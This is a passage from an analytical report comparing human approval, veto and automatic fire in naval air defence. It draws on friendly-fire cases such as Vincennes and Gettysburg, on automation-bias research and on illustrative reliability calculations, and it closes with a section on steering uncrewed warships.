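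The ship can also call the aircraft by radio, but the pilot may be listening to another frequency or may not realise the call is for them. Calling and waiting for an answer might take 20 seconds. A crew has time for that with a drone, but it would use up most of the time available against the 850 m/s missile.

Having several clues helps less if they all pass through the same computer. Eyer says the software on the cruiser USS Gettysburg sometimes delayed Link 16 positions, reports of radar signals and Mode 5 replies. A crew might take the absence of all three as strong evidence of an enemy, even though one fault could explain it.

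### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the next seven minutes. The times are local.

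| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | Iran Air 655 takes off 27 minutes late. Vincennes detects it 47 nautical miles away. |
| 10:18 | The identification supervisor sees a Mode III reply and checks the airline timetable, but doesn't find the flight. |
| 10:19 | The crew starts sending radio warnings. |
| 10:20 | Someone announces on an internal circuit that the contact is an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. |
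| 10:21 | At 28 nautical miles, the captain tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 unless the aircraft turns away. They agree, but tell him to warn it first. |
| 10:22 | The aircraft passes 20 nautical miles and the captain holds fire. An operator begins to report that it is descending and speeding up. |
| 10:24 | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner about eight nautical miles from the ship. |

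All 290 people on the airliner died. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first gave the public an account that was wrong on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described the errors after Fogarty's report appeared. The table compares Crowe's account with Fogarty's findings, except for the last row, which comes from Snopes and compares the crew's memory of the IFF reply with what the consoles showed.

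| | What the inquiry found | What the crew or Crowe reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 feet and climbing | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | More than 500 mph |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Outside it |
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II, a military code |

The Mode II reply probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had pointed the IFF challenge at the area around Bandar Abbas and left it there as the airliner flew away, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

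The false descent is harder to explain. Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that an operator who expected an attack unconsciously changed the data to fit. The combat system may instead have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who called up the old number would then have seen data from the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

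An automatic system using the example rule from the previous section would not have fired, because the airliner was too high, too slow and giving a civilian reply. A system set to fire on hostile contacts might have, because the crew had called the airliner an F-14.

People had the time and information to prevent the shot. The consoles on USS Vincennes showed the correct altitude, and the airliner was still more than a minute from passing over the ship. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, Captain David Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he didn't intervene. He didn't command Vincennes, whose captain had to rely on his own crew's reports while fighting the gunboats.

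Snopes counts seven radio warnings, four on the military emergency frequency and three on the civilian one, but they gave limited protection. An airliner's radios don't normally cover the military frequency, and nobody on Vincennes used the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilots were more likely to answer.

### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

Thirty-six years later, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other, and all four aviators survived. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The timeline combines accounts of the investigation from Air Force Times, The Aviationist (*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025) and WHRO (*Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red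 Sea was marred by preventable*, 2025). Times are GMT on 21 December. The Red Sea is three hours ahead, so it was the 22nd there when Gettysburg fired.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches aircraft for strikes in Yemen. Gettysburg's watch team doesn't properly understand the plan for their return. |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 fails. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain calls his superiors to raise concerns. |
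| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets head back as the watch changes in Gettysburg's CIC. The crew reduces radar coverage so that a helicopter can land. The ship's IFF malfunctions, and so does the radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft. |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet. The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us." |
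| 92 seconds after the first shot | Gettysburg fires at the second jet. |
| Soon afterwards | The crew targets a third jet, but someone shouts "abort" before they fire. |

The watch team believed the Super Hornets were anti-ship cruise missiles. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled these two "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), the new watch didn't know about the IFF fault, but they should have known from other data that the jets were friendly.

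The alert level made the missing IFF reply more dangerous. Eyer says the group was at "Air Warning Red", which requires ships to kill anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A friendly aircraft can then become a target just because its IFF system is broken.

Eyer's account, published before the investigation came out, relies partly on unnamed people. He says one operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but the crew mistook the jet for a missile when the radar found it again. Another recognised the jet's radar signals but reported them with a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

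These people failed to give what the Navy calls "forceful backup", which means speaking up about a mistake and persisting until someone responds. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Under command by negation he could have done so with a single order, but his battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

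The investigators criticised Gettysburg's captain most harshly, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They based that judgement on all the information available to him, including facts that his team failed to tell him. If the contact had been a missile, he might have lost the ship by waiting another half-minute. But he was responsible for knowing the state of his equipment and the skill of his watch, and the investigators said he could have dealt with both.

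Gettysburg's crew and the carrier group had little practice together. A planned ten-day group exercise lasted only two days because no refuelling ship was available, and Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion in its official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

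The summary doesn't mention the equipment, and The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists several. A Navy official acknowledged in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The faults helped cause the mistake, although a better-trained crew might have coped with them.

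An automatic system would probably have fired if its rule covered every unknown contact approaching the ship, and it might have fired at the third jet as well. Under the example rule, it might not have fired at any of the three jets, because the rule's minimum speed is 240 m/s and jets preparing to land on a carrier at night usually slow to about 130 m/s. Public accounts don't give the jets' speeds, though, and a crew expecting slow attack drones might have removed the minimum.

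### The Hessen and an American drone, 2024

In late February 2024, just after joining a European Union mission in the Red Sea, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Accounts differ on the date, ranging from the 24th to the 27th. A German official quoted in B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) said it was unclear whether the drone could be dangerous.

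The crew tried to identify the drone, but it gave no IFF reply and attempts to contact it failed. According to Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation*, the crew then asked liaison staff with the American-led mission, Operation Prosperity Guardian, who said the drone was not theirs. U.S. officials later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone had been flying for that operation.

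The German defence ministry said there was no fault in the chain of command. That is fair as far as the crew's procedure goes, since they checked with the right people and were given wrong information. The drone survived only because of a second failure, a fault in one of the ship's radar systems that made both missiles miss.

*"Hesse" on fire*, a report in the German naval magazine marineforum, says the drone was flying at less than 500 km/h and passing the ship instead of heading for it. Under the example rule, the ship would have held fire, because the drone was too slow and may not have come close enough. The ship would have fired under a rule to shoot down any silent drone within range.

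At 500 km/h, the drone would have needed three minutes to cover 25 km, so the crew had some time to watch its course. But no one on board knew whose drone it was. Human approval didn't help because the approver relied on another headquarters that didn't know where its own side's aircraft were.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot, a land-based missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computers did much more of the identifying than those on Vincennes.

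On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of the way it was flying. The Tornado's IFF was not working. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had prepared them to recognise general threats but not false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that could have given its crew a wider view of the airspace.

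A fully automatic Patriot would have fired too, since the Tornado matched the computer's criteria. A person launched the missile, but had no independent reason to doubt the classification. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the crew had waited. Waiting might have been fatal if the target had been a real missile heading for their radar.

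On 2 April another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* describes a false ballistic missile track on the battery's screens. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without the operators deciding to shoot. Checking the mode before giving the order might have prevented the shot, but once the launchers were ready there was almost no time to stop it.

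The two shootdowns occurred among a very large number of encounters. A Defense Science Board panel later noted that aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very small error rate could cause a few deaths. The panel also criticised how automatic the system was and how readily its operators trusted it.

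### Three Phalanx accidents

Phalanx doesn't use IFF, so it can't identify a friendly target. In these three accidents, the crews' role was mostly to decide when the gun could fire and what else was nearby.

| Ship | What happened | The operator's part | Could someone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS El Paso, 1989 | During an exercise, the gun hit a target drone and fired again as the wreckage fell. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. | The crew had cleared the gun to fire at the drone. The gun fired again by itself. | Probably not once it began firing again. The crew could have kept other ships out of the line of fire. |
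| USS Jarrett, 1991 | During an Iraqi missile attack, the gun fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri. Four rounds hit Missouri. | The crew had left the gun in automatic mode with Missouri nearby. | Only someone with a hand on the hold-fire control. The crew could have changed the mode earlier. |
| Yugiri, 1996 | In an exercise with the U.S. Navy, the Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target. Both aviators survived. | An officer gave the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's reach. | Yes. The officer had only to wait for the aircraft to get clear. |

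An automatic gun fired in all three accidents, but Yugiri's fired after an officer had approved a shot at one object, and it hit another. This makes the Yugiri accident the clearest example of human approval failing to protect anyone.

### Do people check what the computer tells them?

The Patriot crews may have suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments have found this bias in many settings, but few used trained military crews.

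In 2024, Colin Holbrook and his colleagues used simulated drone strikes to test whether a robot's opinion changes how people identify targets. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, decided whether one of them had shown an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their decisions became much less accurate. The participants had little other information, as does an officer who sees a contact only as a symbol on a screen.

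Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a crew worse at checking the computer, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course.

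In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, they noticed it only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who watched the same instruments without an aid. Skitka and Mosier later found that working in pairs did not solve the problem. A navy therefore may not be able to rely on a second watchkeeper to catch the computer's mistakes, since two people who both trust the display may overlook the same thing.

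Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators in the Gettysburg case similarly criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew assumed IFF and Link 16 were working, so they gave too much weight to the absence of a friendly reply.

The crew of the Vincennes believed each other instead of the numbers on their consoles, so automation bias doesn't explain their error. Warning them to be more sceptical of the computer might have made things worse.

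### "A human would have caught it"

People approved the shots at the airliner, the two Super Hornets, the Reaper and the Tornado, so a human in the loop doesn't catch every mistake. The best evidence that a human in the loop can help is the third Super Hornet, which survived because somebody shouted, although the crew had already fired twice by then.

These cases can't show how often people catch mistakes, because nearly all of them are mistakes that nobody caught. When an officer rejects a bad recommendation, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry, and the same is true when a computer correctly holds fire. So counting the wrong shots by people and by machines would not show which is safer.

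The cases show that a person is likely to help when they can judge the target independently. Carlson reached the right answer aboard Sides, away from the shouting on Vincennes. A friendly aircraft's crew or the carrier's flight controllers may also know something that the firing ship's crew doesn't. An officer who only looks at the computer's conclusion and presses a button adds little protection, even with several minutes to decide.

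### "The machine had it right"

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that Fogarty's investigation of the Vincennes incident blamed the operators for misreading the radar data and did not blame Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* also described a crew that misinterpreted data about a slow, climbing airliner. The computer had recorded the correct altitude and IFF reply.

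A combat system can record the right number but display it in a way that is easy to misread. The large displays on Vincennes didn't show altitude, so operators had to watch changing numbers on a small screen to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. If the change of track number misled someone, the combat system also contributed to the error. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, so it evidently saw a problem with them.

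In the other cases the slogan is mostly false. Patriot's computers classified friendly aircraft as missiles, Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, and Gettysburg's combat system failed to give the crew identification data they needed. An automatic rule might have saved the airliner, but it could also have killed the Tornado's crew without any action by an operator.

A navy could use automation to block more shots rather than start them. On Vincennes, a program could have compared the spoken report that the aircraft was descending with the recorded data showing it climbing, and required the captain to confirm that he still wanted to fire. The Mode 5 block already works a little like this, but it failed on Gettysburg because a valid reply didn't get through. The crew would also need a warning when IFF or Link 16 was unreliable, and a new watch would need to see that warning before taking over.

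Such checks could also delay a necessary shot, for example if the computer wrongly labelled a missile as friendly. If the captain took five seconds to override the label, the ship would usually still have time to deal with a drone or an aircraft, but with the 850 m/s missile that delay could leave the ship no time for a second shot.

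## Comparing approval, veto and independent fire in numbers

A navy can compare human approval with automatic fire more directly by calculation than from accident reports, if it can estimate how often the machine and the officer are wrong and how much the officer's delay reduces the chance of an intercept. The estimates below are invented, so the results don't describe any real ship, but they show which numbers matter most.

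### How sure a ship should be before it fires

If a ship fires at a contact, the contact may turn out to be harmless. If the ship holds fire, the contact may turn out to be a missile. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, W the cost of a wrong shot and M the cost of a missed missile. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

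Fire when p > W / (W + M)

If firing on a harmless aircraft is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the ship should fire at anything that is more likely than not to be hostile. The shooting down of Iran Air 655 killed 290 people, and the missiles that hit USS Stark killed 37. Counting only those deaths, the probability that a target is hostile would need to be at least 89 percent to justify firing. If an incoming missile could kill 300 people by sinking the ship, 49 percent would be enough.

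In the earlier IFF example, a silent contact was hostile about half the time when IFF worked normally, but only 15 percent of the time when it had a fault. If failing to shoot at a missile is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing is a 20 percent chance that the contact is hostile. The crew should then fire at a silent contact when IFF is working normally and hold fire when it has a fault.

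The formula holds only if a shot always stops a missile. If a shot works with probability k, then k × M replaces M and the threshold goes up. When both errors are equally harmful and a shot works 75 percent of the time, the threshold rises from 50 to 57 percent certainty. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more information.

The designers of the Ship Self-Defense System used similar reasoning. Prengaman and colleagues list how often they would accept each kind of false action. One false alert to the operators is acceptable every 24 hours. One false recommendation to fire, or one automatic decoy launch at nothing, is acceptable every x hours, where x is classified. The interval is ten times as long for automatic fire by Phalanx and 100 times as long for automatic missile launches. Officers can also choose a "sensitive" setting, which makes the system fire on weaker evidence,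 with a slightly higher chance of a mistake.

### A raid and a busy strait

In this illustration, the machine recognises 99 percent of hostile tracks, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones and stops 90 percent of the missiles it engages. A human approver rejects 70 percent of the wrong flags but also 2 percent of the right ones. Waiting for approval cuts the chance of stopping an engaged missile from 90 to 75 percent.

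The ship stops 89.1 percent of missiles (0.99 × 0.90) under automatic fire and 72.8 percent (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.75) under approval. Approval lowers the chance of firing at a harmless contact from 1 percent to 0.3 percent.

With a veto, the machine fires without waiting for approval, so it still stops 90 percent of the missiles it engages. The supervisor judges contacts as accurately as the approver does, but reacts in time to only half of those the machine flags. The table gives the average results for a raid of nine missiles and one neutral aircraft, and for a strait with two missiles and 198 neutral contacts.

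| Arrangement | Raid: leakers | Raid: false engagements | Strait: leakers | Strait: false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | 0.98 | 0.0100 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Veto, in time half the time | 1.06 | 0.0065 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Approval | 2.45 | 0.0030 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Never firing | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the raid, approval lets through about 1.5 more missiles and avoids 0.007 false engagements, so it is worthwhile only if a false engagement is at least 210 times as bad as a missile getting through. In the strait, approval lets through about 0.33 more missiles and avoids 1.4 false engagements, so it is worthwhile if a false engagement is at least a quarter as bad as a missile getting through.

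The raid figure probably overstates how well approval would work. An officer who needs 10 seconds per track would take 90 seconds to approve nine shots, and the last missiles would have hit by then.

Automatic fire in the strait does slightly worse than never firing, if shooting at a harmless contact is as bad as letting a missile through. The machine flags about two missiles and two harmless contacts, so only half of the flagged contacts are hostile. An approver raises the hostile share of contacts fired on from 50 to 77 percent. In the raid, the same machine's flags are right 99.9 percent of the time.

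Cazares warns in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* that operators stop trusting a detector that raises many false alarms, and ignore it or switch it off, even if it did well in testing. An approver in the strait who had seen several wrong flags might therefore reject far more than 2 percent of the correct ones.

### When a veto is enough

A veto lets few extra missiles through, because the ship loses a shot only when the supervisor wrongly stops it. Its value depends on how often the supervisor reacts in time. In the strait, if a wrong shot is as bad as a missile getting through, the veto does better than approval when the supervisor reacts in time to at least 78 percent of flags. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 98 percent.

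A supervisor who reacts less often is less useful, but the ship is still no worse off than under automatic fire as long as there are at least 2.5 harmless contacts for every missile. In the raid there are far fewer, so most of the supervisor's interventions would stop the ship from shooting at real missiles, and automatic fire would be slightly better.

The calculation gives the supervisor the same chance of reacting in time to every contact. In practice, an airliner or a slow drone allows more time than a missile, so the supervisor would more often react in time to the contacts that most need a second look. This would make the veto more effective than calculated, though the benefit is smaller for a fast jet returning to its carrier, which allows less time.

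### Where the answer flips

Approval adds 0.163 leakers per missile and avoids 0.007 false engagements per harmless contact. If a leaker and a false engagement are equally bad, approval is worth its delay when there are more than 23 harmless contacts per missile (0.163 / 0.007). The raid has about 0.1 per missile and the strait has 99. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row about nurses, which changes both of the approver's error rates.

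| Assumption | Harmless contacts per missile above which approval is better |
|---|---|
| As above | 23 |
| Delay cuts the chance of a stop to 85 percent | 9 |
| Delay cuts the chance of a stop to 50 percent | 58 |
| Approver judges as well as the nurses in Gombolay's experiment | 27 |
| Approver removes only 10 percent of wrong flags | 163 |
| Machine wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless contacts | 233 |
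| A wrong shot is ten times as bad as a leaker | 2.3 |

None of these changes makes approval worthwhile in the raid. In the strait, automatic fire becomes the better choice if the approver catches fewer than about one in six wrong flags, or if the machine wrongly flags fewer than about 0.24 percent of harmless contacts. The nurses rejected more bad and more good advice than the assumed approver, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

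The captain has to choose the setting before knowing how many missiles will come. On most days none do, and approval is then better at almost any delay. But on the day of a raid, the captain may have no early sign that one is coming.

A navy can fairly easily measure how well an approving officer catches wrong targets. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a paper on AI agents, proposes planting wrong but harmless-looking proposals among the real ones and blocking the resulting action before it has any effect. It also proposes recording how long people take to approve and how often they refuse. A crew could do the same in drills with the weapons disabled. If an officer caught 21 of 30 planted false targets, the true rate would probably be between about 50 and 85 percent, well above the one-in-six limit. To test a veto, the crew would record how often the officer objected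 before the launch.

Drills may overstate the share of wrong flags an officer catches, because an officer who expects planted mistakes will look for them. The planted tracks would also have to include cases where the officer sees only what the machine sees. The calculation uses an assumed catch rate of 70 percent for every kind of wrong flag, but the rate could be much lower for the most convincing wrong flags because of automation bias and bad data shared by the officer and the machine.

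### How much does the person contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much an operator affects what a weapon does. The two engineers at Tel Aviv University use entropy, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's classification and Z is whether the ship fires, the person's share is:

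Responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

The top line is the uncertainty that remains, given the machine's classification, about whether the ship will fire. The share is 0 if the officer always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the officer ignores the machine completely.

In the strait, the machine flags about 2 percent of tracks, and the approver lets the ship fire at 64 percent of those. The uncertainty about whether the ship fires at a track, H(Z), is 0.098 bits. Once the machine's output is known, the remaining uncertainty, H(Z given Y), is 0.019 bits, so the approver's share is 19 percent. In the raid, the approver's share is 24 percent.

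The approver therefore has a larger share in the raid, where approval does harm. About 97 percent of the approver's refusals are correct in the strait, while about 96 percent are mistakes in the raid. An approver who tossed a coin for each flag in the strait would score 25 percent, more than the approver who used judgement. The model measures how much a person changes the outcome, so a navy also needs the numbers of leakers and false engagements to know whether the change is for the better.

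Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon whose operator knows the machine's abilities and weighs the evidence perfectly. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from harmless objects, the operator's share was below 20 percent. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. When both were equally good, the share was between 40 and 80 percent, and it was higher when both were poor. The operator's share also rose if the values the operator put on the two kinds of mistake were very different from the designers'.

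They also found that approval and veto can give the same share, because the operator has the same information and the final say in both. This is true only because the model ignores time. In the strait, approval and veto produced quite different results because of time.

Real people don't weigh evidence perfectly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 people to reject defective items by judging their length on a screen, with help from a red or green indicator. Those who had trouble telling the items apart should have relied almost entirely on the more accurate indicator, leaving them a 12 percent share of responsibility. Their actual share was 46 percent, and they did worse than the indicator would have done alone.

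This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that an officer with poor information can reduce a good machine's accuracy even without adding delay. But judging rectangles for points is very different from air defence. The participants also knew their task was to compare two indicators, which may have encouraged them to test their own judgement.

People seem to notice when they have little influence. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the entropy approach to past events, including single ones, so an inquiry could in principle apply it to an accident like those involving Vincennes or Gettysburg.

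### Testing for a mistake that should almost never happen

Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, say that automatic self-defence needs an average of "many, many years" between false engagements, but they don't give a number. The Navy put the first version of the system on 12 amphibious ships. If each ship averaged one false engagement every ten years, the group would have more than one a year. If each averaged one every 100 years, the group would have one about every eight years.

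Showing that a system is this reliable takes a very long time. If false engagements happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a test of length T is e^(−T/m), where m is the average time between them. To be 95 percent sure that m is at least some target, testers must run the system for about three times that long without a false engagement. Showing an average of at least 10 years therefore takes 30 years of testing, and showing 100 years takes 300. All 12 ships would have to run continuously for 25 years to accumulate 300 years of testing, and they would need almost 40 years if one false engagement occurred.

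The ships don't have to fire during such a test. Prengaman and colleagues describe how testers at a land site can count the times the system would have fired by mistake, and a ship at sea could do the same with its weapons disabled. They say the system spent roughly four years in testing. Even if it had run continuously for all that time without a false engagement, this would have shown only that the average time between false engagements was more than about 16 months.

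The engineers therefore calculate the rate instead of waiting to observe it. As Thomas and colleagues explain, the tracking system measures how many stray radar returns surround each contact and estimates how often returns that dense would form a false track by chance. Each further detection that fits the track makes it less likely that the track arose by chance. The ship fires automatically only when the estimate is low enough. This works if the model of stray returns is right, and testers can check the model by counting false tracks at earlier stages, where they are much more frequent.

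The estimate doesn't cover shots at real, harmless aircraft. If a ship meets 20 harmless aircraft a day, one false engagement in ten years means one mistake in 73,000 contacts, compared with one in 100 for the machine in the strait.

The standard is much lower in the strait, where automatic fire beats approval if the machine wrongly flags fewer than 0.24 percent of harmless contacts. About 1,270 harmless contacts without a wrong flag would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this threshold, which would take about two months at 20 contacts a day. A navy could find out fairly quickly whether to use automatic fire for a dangerous passage, but it couldn't show that leaving it on for years was safe. The contacts would have to resemble those in the strait, since two months of airliners on the open ocean would reveal little about how often the machine wrongly flags helicopters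 and low-flying jets near a coast.

Testers also know less than they should about how many missiles the system stops. DOT&E found that the Navy had completed only one of nine required firing tests for one class of amphibious ship and was deploying those ships with "uncharacterized self-defense capabilities". According to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*, which covers testing in early 2024, the Navy had not conducted the remaining tests of that version. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, describes statistical methods that combine results from several phases of testing when operational results are scarce, but these methods can't replace the missing firings.

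### When the software learns

The test-time calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If a navy retrains the software every six months, each version runs for only six ship-years on 12 ships. Six ship-years with no false engagements would show an average of at least two years between false engagements, and the count would restart with the next version. Ordinary updates cause the same problem. In tests in 2004, the Ship Self-Defense System sometimes performed worse with a new build.

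Engineers can shorten this by recording the tracks that ships meet and running each new version of the software on the recordings. A computer might process years of tracks in days. If the developers also train the software on those recordings, they would have to keep some out of training for testing, because a good result on the others may only mean that the software has memorised them. A recording also can't show how a pilot would have reacted if the new version had turned the ship or sent a warning.

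A learned classifier may assign a track a 99.9 percent probability of being hostile, and the firing threshold requires such a number. The older system's estimate comes from counting stray returns, so engineers can check each step. They can check the classifier's number only by comparing it with what the tracks turned out to be. About one in 1,000 tracks scored at 99.9 percent should be harmless, and confirming that rate takes thousands of such tracks. Most of the hostile examples would have to come from simulations or target drones.

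Software that kept learning at sea would be even harder to test, because the version that fired might differ from the one tested. A navy could freeze the software before each deployment and retrain it only afterwards. It would then deploy the version it had tested, but the software couldn't adapt if the enemy changed tactics during the deployment.

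## Running a warship with no crew aboard

Most of a destroyer's crew do jobs other than firing weapons, such as steering the ship, running its engines, putting out fires and controlling flooding. A navy that wants nobody aboard has to give this work to machines, or to people elsewhere who may lose contact with the ship. The uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) that navies have sent to sea so far are much smaller than a destroyer, and few of them carry weapons.

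### Steering

Software can steer by the same rules that people follow, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea. If two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way early and by enough for the other to notice. The other ship keeps its course and speed unless it becomes clear that the first isn't giving way. Ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard, and a ship overtaking another keeps clear of it.

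The software first has to work out whether two ships will come too close. A standard formula gives the time until they are nearest to each other:

Time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

Here r and v are the other ship's position and velocity relative to this one. The dot means multiplying the eastward parts, multiplying the northward parts and adding the two results.

Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 20 knots. Another ship is 5 nautical miles to the east and 5 to the north, heading west at 20 knots. By the formula, they will collide in 15 minutes if neither changes course or speed. The other ship is to starboard, so the uncrewed ship must give way. If it turns 40 degrees to starboard at once, it passes behind the other ship and stays at least 2.4 nautical miles away. If it makes the same turn three minutes before the collision, it passes half a nautical mile away, and the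 time the turn takes would reduce that distance further.

Other parts of the rules are harder to program. A powered ship must keep clear of a boat that is fishing, so the software has to recognise one from its lights, its shape or its behaviour, and radar may miss a small wooden boat. When the ship has the right to hold its course, the software must judge when to stop relying on the other vessel to turn. The rules also let a captain break them to avoid immediate danger, and they set no minimum distance between ships.

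Public tests show that software can handle ordinary traffic. GovCIO Media's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* reports that software on a small USV avoided fixed and moving traffic on a long offshore run while obeying the collision rules. OKDIARIO's *The U.S. Navy wants to spread thousands of robot boats* reports that four larger American USVs sailed 46,651 nautical miles on a Pacific deployment, mostly under automatic control. Even if none of them hit anything, that distance would show with 95 percent confidence only that they average at least 15,500 nautical miles between collisions, which a ship travelling at 10 knots covers in about 65 days.

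In August 2025 Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat had stalled and another had run into it and jumped over its deck.

Crewed ships also collide, sometimes because of their controls. The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. The destroyer was overtaking the tanker, and its helmsman was having trouble holding course, so the captain ordered another sailor to take over the engine controls and leave the helmsman with only the steering. While making this change on touchscreens, the sailors moved the steering to the second console by mistake. The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering.

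The rudder had moved to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the crew to slow the ship, but the controls for the two propellers weren't linked, and the sailor at the second console at first slowed only the left one. This turned the ship farther left, into the path of the tanker. They collided about three minutes after the helmsman lost control, and ten sailors were killed.

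The steering equipment worked throughout. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that the crew had been using a backup mode in which one console could take over steering without the other's agreement. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

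A ship that steers itself has no helmsman who could become confused, but an operator ashore still needs a way to take over. If the operator assumes the software is steering while the software is set to leave steering to the operator, the same kind of accident could happen.

On 12 February 2025 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided at night with a merchant ship, the Besiktas-M, near Port Said, Egypt. Nobody was injured. The Navy dismissed the carrier's captain eight days later, and its investigators found that the bridge team could have avoided the collision. Software that constantly recalculated the closest approach might have helped by warning the team sooner. It would have helped McCain's crew less, because they could see the tanker but didn't understand why their own ship was turning.

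### Engines and power

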